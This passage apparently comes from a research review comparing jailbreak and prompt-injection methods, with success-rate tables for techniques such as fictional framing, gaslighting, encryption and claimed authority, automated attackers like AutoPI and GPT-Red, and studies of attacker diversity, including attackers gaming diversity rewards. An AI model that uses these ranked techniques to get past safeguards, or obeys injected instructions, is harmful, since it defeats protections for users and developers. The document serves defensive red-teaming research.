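The researchers ran every chain on 520 harmful requests and sent the results to three older models. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4o mini judged the answer unsafe and a classifier found that the answer addressed the original request. The table shows the share of requests on which each mutator succeeded by itself.

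| Mutator | DeepSeek chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting (false claims about what is acceptable) | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Cognitive hacking (fallacious arguments) | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Assigned role | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
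| Text for the model to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Obfuscation with symbols | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fiction was far ahead of everything else. The other 11 mutators averaged 7.3% on DeepSeek, 9.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.4% on GPT-4 Turbo.

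Many chains failed before the target saw them, because the second rewrite destroyed the first. Bugnot and colleagues used classifiers to check whether both changes survived in the final prompt. They compared the classifiers with human labels on 266 prompts and found an average accuracy of 91.67%. For each model, they then set aside the pairs whose number of surviving prompts fell below the median, which left about half of the 132. Among the chains they describe, some reinforced each other and others interfered or added nothing:

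| Chain | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Obfuscation, then another mutator | In most chains, no prompt kept both changes |
| Encryption, then paraphrasing | The two changes did not survive together |
| Order to ignore instructions, combined with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing | Both changes survived in 338 prompts on average, but only 0.76% of those succeeded |
| A weaker mutator, then fiction | Usually better than the weaker mutator but worse than fiction alone |
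| Fiction, then another mutator | Generally worse than fiction alone |
| Gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation, then examples of compliance | Better than either part on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo |

Changes to meaning survived better than changes to format. On average, gaslighting survived in about 420 of the 520 prompts, presumably because a false claim can stay in the text while another mutator adds a story around it. Swapped symbols are easier to lose, since a language model asked to rewrite them will probably produce normal spelling.

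Depending on the target, only 5% to 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (about 7 to 18) kept both changes and had a higher ASR than either mutator alone. Adding a strong technique to a weak one often improved on the weak one, but the strong technique would have done better by itself.

The paper is inconsistent about whether any pair of techniques improved success on all three models. The text says none did, but one table marks gaslighting followed by fiction as a gain on all three. The text also says that adding fiction second gave lower success than fiction alone, so the table may show gains over gaslighting only.

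The 5% to 14% could be too high, because any improvement counted, however small. On DeepSeek, obfuscation and orders to ignore instructions each succeeded 0.4% of the time. The median chain on that model had 134 prompts that kept both changes, and one success in 134 would be enough to make this chain look better than either mutator alone. The researchers also measured each chain only on prompts that kept both changes, but measured single mutators on all 520 requests. If the prompts that kept both changes came from easier requests, the chain would look more effective than it is.

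The figure could also be too low. Half of the pairs could not count toward it because their changes rarely survived together, and a person combining the same techniques carefully might have kept both. A chain can also succeed on some requests where both parts fail, even when its ASR is lower than that of its better part, and these successes can't be seen in the averages.

Bugnot and colleagues intended the experiment as a lower bound, since its attacks did not adapt to the target's replies and chained at most two steps. Other attacks combine techniques less mechanically. The program *RedDarwin* (2026) merges parts of two attacks into one procedure instead of applying them in sequence, and some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected stack several strategies. Combining techniques by hand still does not guarantee success. In the student challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran,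 even the best pair succeeded in only 6 of 20 conversations.

### Getting past a defense

Without added defenses, a single technique may already succeed so often that combining it with another leaves little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues found this with two attacks on three small open models from 2024. One attack rewrites a request as a code-completion task, and the other randomly changes the request's characters. When each attack was allowed 100 tries per request, the code attack succeeded on 95% to 97% of 100 harmful requests, and the character changes succeeded on 62% to 92%.

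The researchers then added SAGE, a defense that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Target | Code task, one try | Character changes, 100 tries | Code task, 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as a combination of the code task with repeated search. Each part almost always fails on its own, but the combination succeeds 9 to 68 times as often as the sum of their separate rates. However, the code task gets only one try when tested alone. At 4.7% per try, at least one of 100 independent tries would almost always succeed if all requests were equally difficult, so repetition alone could explain the increase.

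A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, separates the effects of the two techniques more clearly. Against SAGE, repeating a fixed prompt 100 times succeeded on 7 requests without the code task and 67 with it. Against a classifier that screens requests, changing the prompt between tries mattered more, raising the number of successful requests from 13 to 57 with the encoding held constant. A technique that seems to add nothing against one defense may be essential against another, so teams should test combinations on the complete system that users will face.

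Many of the successes against SAGE were also mild. When the researchers counted only answers with usable detail, the counts of broken requests fell from 67, 22 and 15 to 24, 8 and 1.

*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results. Adding computer-found strings to the prompts that PAIR refines raised success on Llama 3 from 58.4% to 91.6%. Adding the strings to an attack based on a word-guessing game left that attack's success rate unchanged. The paper reports that both combinations got past two defenses that had fully blocked the single attacks. That would make even the second combination worth testing, though it had no advantage on an undefended model.

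### Composites on the flagship models of July 2026

The largest recent test of combinations comes from the research organization FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques, which they call primitives, mostly by adapting published or publicly shared methods. The set has four parts:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a fictitious document.
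- 21 augmentations add something to the attack, such as a persona or an appeal to authority.
- 17 transforms change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the first reply.

A composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with all its details filled in. Each variant had one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transform because chaining them tends to produce prompts the model cannot parse. Even with this limit, more than 100 million variants were possible.

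The researchers tested 1,500 combinations of techniques. A program selected 1,000 at random, split about evenly among the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 with the same split, choosing the other primitives in each combination based on what tends to work.

The requests covered five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers tested in three stages. A variant first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested the remaining variants on all 72 requests in that area and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The table shows how many variants reached that standard in at least one area.

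| Model | Of 1,000 random variants | Of 500 expert variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% and 46% were. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

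The zeros are good evidence that random combinations of these techniques rarely work on the other four models, but there could still be many exceptions. With no successes in 1,000 random variants, the true share of variants that work could be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be 300,000 working jailbreaks out of 100 million variants. The test would also miss a combination that works only on a few kinds of request, because that combination would fail the first stage or fall short of 75% later.

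The automated judges probably also missed some universal jailbreaks. On 600 answers that people had labeled, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of true successes. In biology, they missed about a third of true successes. If that rate held for every variant, a variant that always worked would score only about 67% in biology and miss the cutoff. The rate must vary, because some expert variants reached the cutoff in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

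Timm and colleagues tested which primitives helped by comparing the random variants that included each one with those that did not. The expert's five most favored primitives all raised the average success rate, while five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. These averages can hide interactions between primitives. For example, a primitive that adds ten points with half of its partners and subtracts ten with the other half has an average effect of zero. The main results also compare only whole variants, so they do not show how often a composite worked where its parts would have failed.

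Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which keep changing a prompt in response to the target's replies or internal activity. These include programs that refine a prompt over many rounds and adaptive conversations such as Crescendo. Such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models, but running them on every request would have cost far more. The follow-ups make some variants multi-turn, but they are scripted and cannot react to the model's replies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fixed combinations in this test, but an adaptive attacker might still find combinations that work on them.

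### Testing the parts first

A team can find out whether a combination adds anything by trying each of its parts separately on the same requests. With four variants of each of the five families, there are 20 single techniques to test. The team can set aside the requests that the model complies with under any single technique and try combinations only on the rest. There are 160 ways to pair variants from two different families, or 320 if order matters, so the team will probably have to test a sample of the pairs.

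On the most resistant target that Bugnot and colleagues tested, 5% of pairs outperformed the better of their two techniques alone. At that rate, ten random pairs have a 40% chance of including at least one that does. At 14%, the chance is 78%. Each technique also needs as many attempts alone as the pair gets. Otherwise, a request that would have succeeded with the persona alone on the tenth try could be counted as a success for combining the persona with Welsh.

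## How many techniques automated search reaches

A program can easily try every technique separately before combining any, which is tedious for people. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis built around their PIATLAS taxonomy, does this for prompt injection.

### A sweep through 132 sub-techniques

The 34 techniques in PIATLAS divide into 132 sub-techniques. In each test scenario, an AI agent working on a user's task comes across injected instructions to do something else, such as send someone a link.

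AutoPI starts with a seed, a hand-written injection that comes with the benchmark. If the seed fails, a language model reads the definition of one sub-technique, usually with an example, and writes a short line that uses it. AutoPI plants the line, runs the agent once and checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In one scenario, the seventh attempt succeeded by imitating an error message. If all 132 sub-techniques fail, the program returns to each failed line and writes up to three variants, guided by a judge's diagnosis of why earlier versions failed. It stops at the first success, or after at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

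Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 scenarios. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance. Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against increasingly robust targets, rewarding it for successful attacks. AutoDojo uses a language model to repeatedly improve its injections. The target in the table is Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds.

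| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 of 34 |
| AutoPI, sweep and variants | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, seed and variants of it | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three easier suites) | 21 of 34 |

The success rates for PIMiner and CtH come from runs that used as much compute as AutoPI's sweep with variants, including any prior training. AutoDojo used about three times that amount and skipped the hardest group of scenarios. For the technique counts, PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo all ran for longer than an equal share of compute would have allowed.

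Claude Opus 5.5 read each successful text three times, in separate sessions, without knowing which program had written it. A technique counted if Claude found it in at least two readings, whether or not AutoPI had requested it. Only 78% of the successful sweep lines contained the requested technique. Rainbow Teaming files prompts under the requested style, so it would have mislabeled the rest.

AutoPI's lead is smaller when the attackers are compared on equal numbers of successes. In random samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's sweep with variants included 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner's 20.4 and CtH's 16.5. Much of the difference between 31 and 22 therefore comes from techniques that rarely worked. But the seed alone had broken 98 scenarios for AutoPI, and those identical successes filled part of its samples. In samples of 132 successes from scenarios that the seed did not break, AutoPI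 averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

AutoPI's rivals, CtH, PIMiner and AutoDojo, relied on a few techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to act. Scenario framing, the PIATLAS class that includes personas and fiction, appeared in 16 of AutoPI's successful attacks, one each of PIMiner's and CtH's, and none of AutoDojo's. Fiction, encoding and language switching succeeded only for AutoPI. One of its injections worked because the whole instruction was in French.

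Splitting up the text, rewording it and appealing to emotion each succeeded for a rival but never in AutoPI's sweep. The sweep tried emotional appeals on every scenario it failed to break, more than 500, so emotional appeals alone seem to be weak against this agent. But these were the harder scenarios, and AutoPI's successful lines had a median length of only 31 words, which leaves little room to build up an emotional situation. The rivals' injections typically combined several techniques, so emotion may have contributed little to the ones that worked.

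### What the 31 techniques leave out

AutoPI tests only prompt injection, and a technique such as fiction may work differently in a jailbreak. The test also excludes multi-turn attacks, because each injection is fixed before the agent reads it.

AutoPI used one sub-technique per injection, so it did not test combinations systematically. The sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. Real injections often combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median template in published collections uses three.

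Results on other targets are less clear. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep with variants broke six of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and the seed alone broke four. AutoPI reached nine techniques and CtH seven, but with so few successes, one more or one fewer could change the ranking.

On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, the order was reversed. AutoPI's sweep with variants broke 14 scenarios, PIMiner broke 16 and CtH broke 15. Samples of eight successes contained an average of 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI, because each PIMiner injection used about five techniques and each AutoPI injection used fewer than two. A program that puts five techniques in every message can reach a high count quickly without showing that any of them works alone.

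### Success and coverage pull apart

With the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario, AutoPI broke more of the AgentDojo scenarios by refining the seed than by running the sweep with variants, but refinement reached 20 techniques and the sweep reached 31. Refinement had found all 20 by attempt 100, and its later attempts broke more scenarios without adding techniques. The sweep had reached 24 by attempt 100 and found the other 7 later.

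Refinement works well only if the seed is good. The AgentDojo seed broke no scenarios on IPI Arena, and refining it there for 529 attempts broke 12, two fewer than the sweep with variants. A team with a strong seed can run both strategies, which together broke 70.6% of the scenarios on AgentDojo and reached 32 techniques.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches, without a fixed list of goals, for ways to attack an agent. Each test combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as a calendar or mailbox. The program maps the routes by which text from each environment could influence the agent's actions, and records which steps have worked, which have failed and which are untested. Its Explore component proposes tests on little-known routes, and its Exploit component repeats and extends what has worked. A third component writes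 the injection, which keeps the search from turning into endless rewording.

In the comparison described earlier, a search that only exploited had a slightly higher ASR than one that only explored, but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities. The combined system succeeded in about half of its tests. It reached 98.4% of the agents' tools and every environment, for no more than $2 per vulnerability. A developer can learn from these coverage figures which parts of the agent the search reached, but not how many injection methods worked there.

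ASR can also mislead developers who are choosing a defense. Damianakis and Psounis report that ASPIRE's researchers tested three defenses. PIGuard, a model that detects injections, reduced ASR the most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, fewer than the 18.8% that MELON removed. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

A search can produce more attacks without finding new kinds. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single improved agent found five attacks of one type on GPT-4o mini, while a group of three simpler agents found two attacks of two types. Such small counts could easily be due to chance, since the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16 when the researchers repeated similar searches with different random starting points. In a larger test, the number of attack types reached four with about 20 agents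 and rose no further, while the number of attacks rose to 54 with 100 agents. The types described what the injection made the target do, such as writing a file, so the limit of four does not measure how many techniques the agents used.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on success, the model gets no extra reward for succeeding in a new way.

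Suppose an automated attacker uses personas and encodings equally often, and personas succeed 30% of the time and encodings 10%. In a simplified model of training, each round reweights the techniques in proportion to their success rates. Personas then make up 75% of the attacks after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. The target is as vulnerable to encodings as before, but the attacker now rarely tries them.

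A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of attacks for the same request and compares their rewards. Attack i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + η),

where r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, r̄ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes score the same whether they use four techniques or one.

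Luck can decide which technique takes over. If two techniques work equally well, the one with more successes in the first groups becomes more common, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. Training also seldom rewards rare techniques, because one that the attacker uses once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16.

Automated search can also narrow to a few techniques because of the examples it stores. PIMiner shows its attacker model examples of strategies that have worked, and Damianakis and Psounis report that about 80% of these examples come from two of its seven strategies.

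### Three runs that lost over a third of their variety

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing during training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both small open models. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from its successes by GRPO. It did this twice before the defender trained on the attacks that had worked. Over 12 rounds, the attacker received 24 updates.

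To measure variety, Tava had each version of the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers, and similar texts got similar numbers. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is

ADR = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained),

where d_b is the average distance between attacks on request b, and the sums run over the requests that have at least two valid attacks from both versions. An ADR of 1 means that training preserved the original spread, and 0.75 means that the attacker lost a quarter of it. The table shows the results after round 12.

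| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| ADR, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests broken by the first attack, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Successful training attacks that used hypothetical framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Obfuscation fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, and roleplay, which Tava counts separately from fiction, fell from 3.9% to 2.2%.

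Roleplay's share of successful attacks fell from 3.9% to 2.2%, but the number of successful roleplay attacks rose from roughly 21 to 124 because total successes in those two periods rose from 541 to 5,616. The attacker had become better at roleplay but had improved far more at hypothetical framing.

ADR also includes failed attacks. The untrained attacker almost always failed, so part of its variety came from useless attempts, and dropping those would lower ADR without losing any working technique. Attack length also affects ADR, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and attacks nearly doubled in length in two of the runs. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss of variety but did not eliminate it.

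The final figures are less certain because of how Tava chose to stop after round 12. The choice was partly about budget, but Tava had already seen the results of update 22, when the whole interval for ADR was below 0.75 in all three runs. None of the checks at rounds 4 and 8 had met the criterion for reduced diversity, which required both an interval entirely below 0.75 and continued attack success. ADR also fluctuated, rising in run 1 from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. Stopping when ADR was low could therefore have exaggerated the loss of diversity, though the overall trend was downward in every run.

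All three runs used the same pair of models and rewarded only success. Without runs that rewarded variety or kept the defender fixed, the experiment cannot show which part of the training caused the narrowing. It reproduces a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported from similar training.

### Training for variety

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI tried to keep its attacker varied by training it with reinforcement learning against a diverse group of defender models, which trained at the same time. The attacker receives a reward for a valid, successful attack, and the defenders receive one for resisting and finishing their original task. A trick that works on one defender may fail on another, and defenders learn to resist tricks that the attacker uses too often. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red had settled on a narrow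 class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

GPT-Red can test a draft on the defender and revise it based on the result before submitting it. It can also write code that combines several attack strategies. In one example, it planted a search result that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender treated the text as its own reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), presents the system as a way to find vulnerabilities before wider deployment, since the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests.

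Wallace and colleagues want an attacker that can produce different types of attack even for the same goal. But Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI judged GPT-Red's diversity by inspection, so nobody can compare its coverage with AutoPI's 31 techniques.

Another approach is to reward variety directly, but the attacker may then learn to score well on variety without finding new techniques. RL-Hammer, a 2025 program for prompt injection, tended to settle on one pattern when rewarded for success. Damianakis and Psounis recount that its researchers also found attackers exploiting diversity rewards. An attacker can use the same trick each time and make its texts look more different by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words at the start.

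Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by rewarding its red-teaming system for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. Damianakis and Psounis cite the company's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon for this, but the report doesn't list the techniques or give coverage figures. Someone or something still has to decide whether a technique is new, and outsiders can't check those decisions without the list.

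Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, changed the training data instead of the reward. Their attacker, Gemma 3 27B, wrote jailbreaks aimed at 14 categories of harm. They trained it to prefer attacks that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B over those that had not. In one version, they started from a larger set of successful attacks and removed those most similar to others. In another, they also trained the attacker to prefer prompts that resembled real users' messages.

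The table shows four measures. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attempts in it succeed. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. Fidelity measures how well a language model trained on real users' prompts predicts the generated prompts, relative to the real ones. A score of 0.5 means the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of the real ones.

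| Attacker | Categories covered | ASR by attempts | Topics | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Similar successes removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Also trained for realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Removing similar attacks nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered ASR by less than four points. The last version beat the untrained attacker on all four measures, though it succeeded less often than the attacker trained only on successes. Training can therefore make an attacker both more successful and more varied, at least in the topics it covers.

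### How measures of diversity mislead

These programs count different things, so their results are not directly comparable. For each measure, the table gives one way an attacker could score high without finding much.

| Measure | What raises it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance | Texts that look different to an embedding model | One trick with irrelevant openings looks varied |
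| Technique coverage | At least one success with each listed technique | One message with five techniques gets credit for all five |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | New combinations of consequence, method and environment | One method, four consequences and five environments give 20 vulnerabilities |
| Topics | Harmful requests about different subjects | One persona works for every subject |

Embedding distance doesn't require a list of techniques, so it can register an attack that nobody has named. But the result depends on the embedding model. Damianakis and Psounis measured distances between successful AgentDojo attacks after masking the attackers' goals. With one embedding model, AutoPI's sweep with variants had a slightly higher distance than PIMiner (0.47 versus 0.45). With another, PIMiner had the highest distance, at 0.53, and AutoPI reached at most 0.50. On scenarios that the seed did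 not break, AutoPI had the highest distance with both models.

Runs with similar distances can also use different mixtures of techniques. In Tava's experiment, runs 1 and 3 ended with almost the same ADR, but hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3. A team that looked only at ADR would have missed that run 1 relied far more on a single technique.

Technique coverage is easier to interpret, and an attacker cannot raise it by changing capital letters. But a technique counts as covered whether it has one success or 500, so the count is sensitive to labeling mistakes. If a labeler wrongly found a rare technique in 1% of texts, an attacker with 800 successes would get about eight false sightings of it, when one is enough for the technique to count as covered. Requiring two of three readings to agree reduces this risk, unless the readings make the same mistake.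 In a check against labels partly settled by one of the researchers, a single reading by Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 score of 0.89 for techniques.

As with Rainbow Teaming's archive, even full coverage would provide no evidence about techniques missing from the list. Damianakis and Psounis also point out that adding a technique to the list can lower the coverage percentage even if the attacker has not changed.

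Counting distinct vulnerabilities helps a developer who has to protect each tool and data source. But a vulnerability may count as new just because an old injection was planted in a new place. ASPIRE's exploring search found 81 vulnerabilities, and we can't tell from that total alone whether they involved five methods or 50.

Comparing the techniques in pairs of successful attacks avoids some of these problems. The Jaccard distance between two attacks is the share of their combined techniques that only one of them uses. If one attack uses authority and urgency and another uses authority and fiction, they share one of three techniques, so the distance is 2/3. On AgentDojo, the average distance was 0.75 for AutoPI's sweep with variants, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for CtH. This measure favors AutoPI for a different reason, because its attacks use fewer techniques and so are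 less likely to share one.

### What narrow attacks teach a model

Training a model against one kind of attack can leave it open to others, as with Claude v1.3 and roleplay. When developers train models on a program's successful attacks, the variety of those attacks therefore matters.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that generated attacks can succeed without being useful training data. In one experiment, which Damianakis and Psounis summarize, researchers added attacks generated by a program trained with reinforcement learning to a model's safety training. The attacks clustered around two templates. Afterwards, a type of attack absent from that training succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The increase is modest, but the added attacks did not provide the protection one would hope for.

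The researchers' own defense, ReTA, rewards its attacker for using different ways to make an injected task look like part of the agent's work. It also trains the defender to reason about whether an action serves the user's task. Adding that reasoning to training on attacks reduced the attack success rate of an adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%. This reduction came from the reasoning, so it does not show how much the wider range of attacks helped.

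Dabas and colleagues offer more direct evidence for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which breaks jailbreaks down into recurring skills. Damianakis and Psounis report that models resisted unseen attacks better when their training examples covered more skills, even with the number of examples held constant. This control matters because a broader collection is often also larger, and the extra examples might help by themselves.

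A gap in training can also make a model worse in a related situation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes training the model to recognize prompt injections in tool results. Damianakis and Psounis write that this training made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

Training a model on a few kinds of attack sometimes appears to protect it against others. SecAlign, a defense against prompt injection, trains models on two simple kinds of attack, and the trained models reportedly also resisted stronger, unfamiliar ones. Attackers who adapted their methods later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. A model that resists unfamiliar attacks in a fixed test may therefore still fail when someone searches for weaknesses in that particular model.

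Even training on varied attacks may not give lasting protection. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse the attacks that Jailbreak-Zero had found, then trained the attacker against the new version and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacker's ASR had fallen only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and it still found successful attacks on 306 topics per category, down from 321. The model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts also remained vulnerable to a new search. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so we do not know whether its 31 techniques would give better protection than CtH's 21, which came with about twice as many successes.

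## Direct comparisons of human and automated red teams

A developer who already employs human testers needs to know whether a program would find what they miss. Several studies have compared people with programs, but they mostly counted how many requests or scenarios each succeeded on. The results depend heavily on how much time, information and help each had.

### Experts in conversation, programs in one message

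*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks. The work took place at Scale AI, which does commercial red-teaming. The successful human conversations became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset.

Human testers and automated programs both tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests from four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Most of the testers had attacked at least three frontier language models before those models were released. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request, each starting from scratch. They used a chat window and could send unlimited messages. The programs ran on their default settings and sent one message per attempt, though two of them could also read the model's internal values. An attack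 by either side counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

The table shows the share of requests that each side broke.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Best single program | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |
| All programs together | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |

The 0% automated attack success rates for CYGNET come from its developers' paper. Li and colleagues warn against comparing them with the human result because the two tests may have used different system prompts. Among the defenses they tested themselves, only LAT kept every automated attack below 10% while humans succeeded on more than 70% of requests. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, since the six together succeeded on 68.3% of requests, although no single attack exceeded 35%. The combined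 rate is higher partly because six attacks have more chances to succeed than one.

People did better than the programs on all four defenses, but part of their advantage may have come from being able to hold a conversation, which the programs could not do. About 92% of people's successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. If that share was the same on every defense, people broke only about 4% of requests on RR and 6% on LAT with a single message, close to the best program's results. These figures may understate what people could do with one message, since they had no reason to limit themselves to one. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated attack most like their testers' approach, because its code was not yet public. They say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not show that human red-teaming is superior.

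The testers labeled each success with one main tactic from a list of seven. Obfuscation, gradual escalation and direct requests worked on all four defenses. The list puts translation under obfuscation and groups roleplay, urgency and emotional appeals under "request framing". Because each conversation has only one label, the counts leave out any other techniques the tester used.

The testers' comments suggest that they adapted to each defense and then formed new habits. Several found that fiction, normally a favorite, worked poorly on some defenses, so they replaced forbidden words with harmless or invented ones. One tester called a particular fictional premise the "workhorse" against DERTA. Another comment describes using the same stylized input in many of the submissions against CYGNET. Commenting was optional, so these remarks cannot show how common such habits were.

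People had less success with specialist material than against any of the four HarmBench defenses. In a separate test, they tried to recover biology knowledge that a training method was supposed to have removed from the model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined.

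### Stronger programs

People outperformed programs in 2024 partly because the programs were weak. In that test, six programs had a combined success rate of 8.3% against RR, a defense from the Circuit Breakers family, compared with 51.7% for people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later reported that a program trained by reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench.

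The new program had advantages over the human testers. It received a description of the defense and, after every attempt, a score that drew on the probability the target assigned to the harmful answer. It also had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, and it learned across sessions. The two tests may have used different versions of the defended model, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the result is evidence against treating the earlier 8.3% as a limit on what automation can do.

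In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), also at Scale AI, got commercial language models to act as red-teamers. Each attacker model planned an approach, talked to the target over several turns, received a verdict from a judge and worked out what to change. Its failed attempts stayed in its context, so it could learn from them. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the attacker, the method had an ASR of 97.5% on GPT-4o, which Kritz and colleagues say matches the rate of expert human red-teamers.

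The benchmark contains 200 requests, so a score of 97.5% leaves about five unbroken. When both sides score that high, the comparison can't show which is stronger. It also doesn't show whether they used the same techniques. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was a harder target, and the best attacker, OpenAI's o3, reached 60.5% on it.

The attacker models also had human help. An experienced red-teamer wrote the conversation that got them to take part, and human experts supplied some of the strategies. The models could also choose their own, but the experts' strategies raised success more clearly on robust targets such as Claude Sonnet 3.5. A program that matches experts while using their strategies has shown that it can carry those strategies out, but not that it can find what the experts overlooked.

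### A competition on 29 shared scenarios

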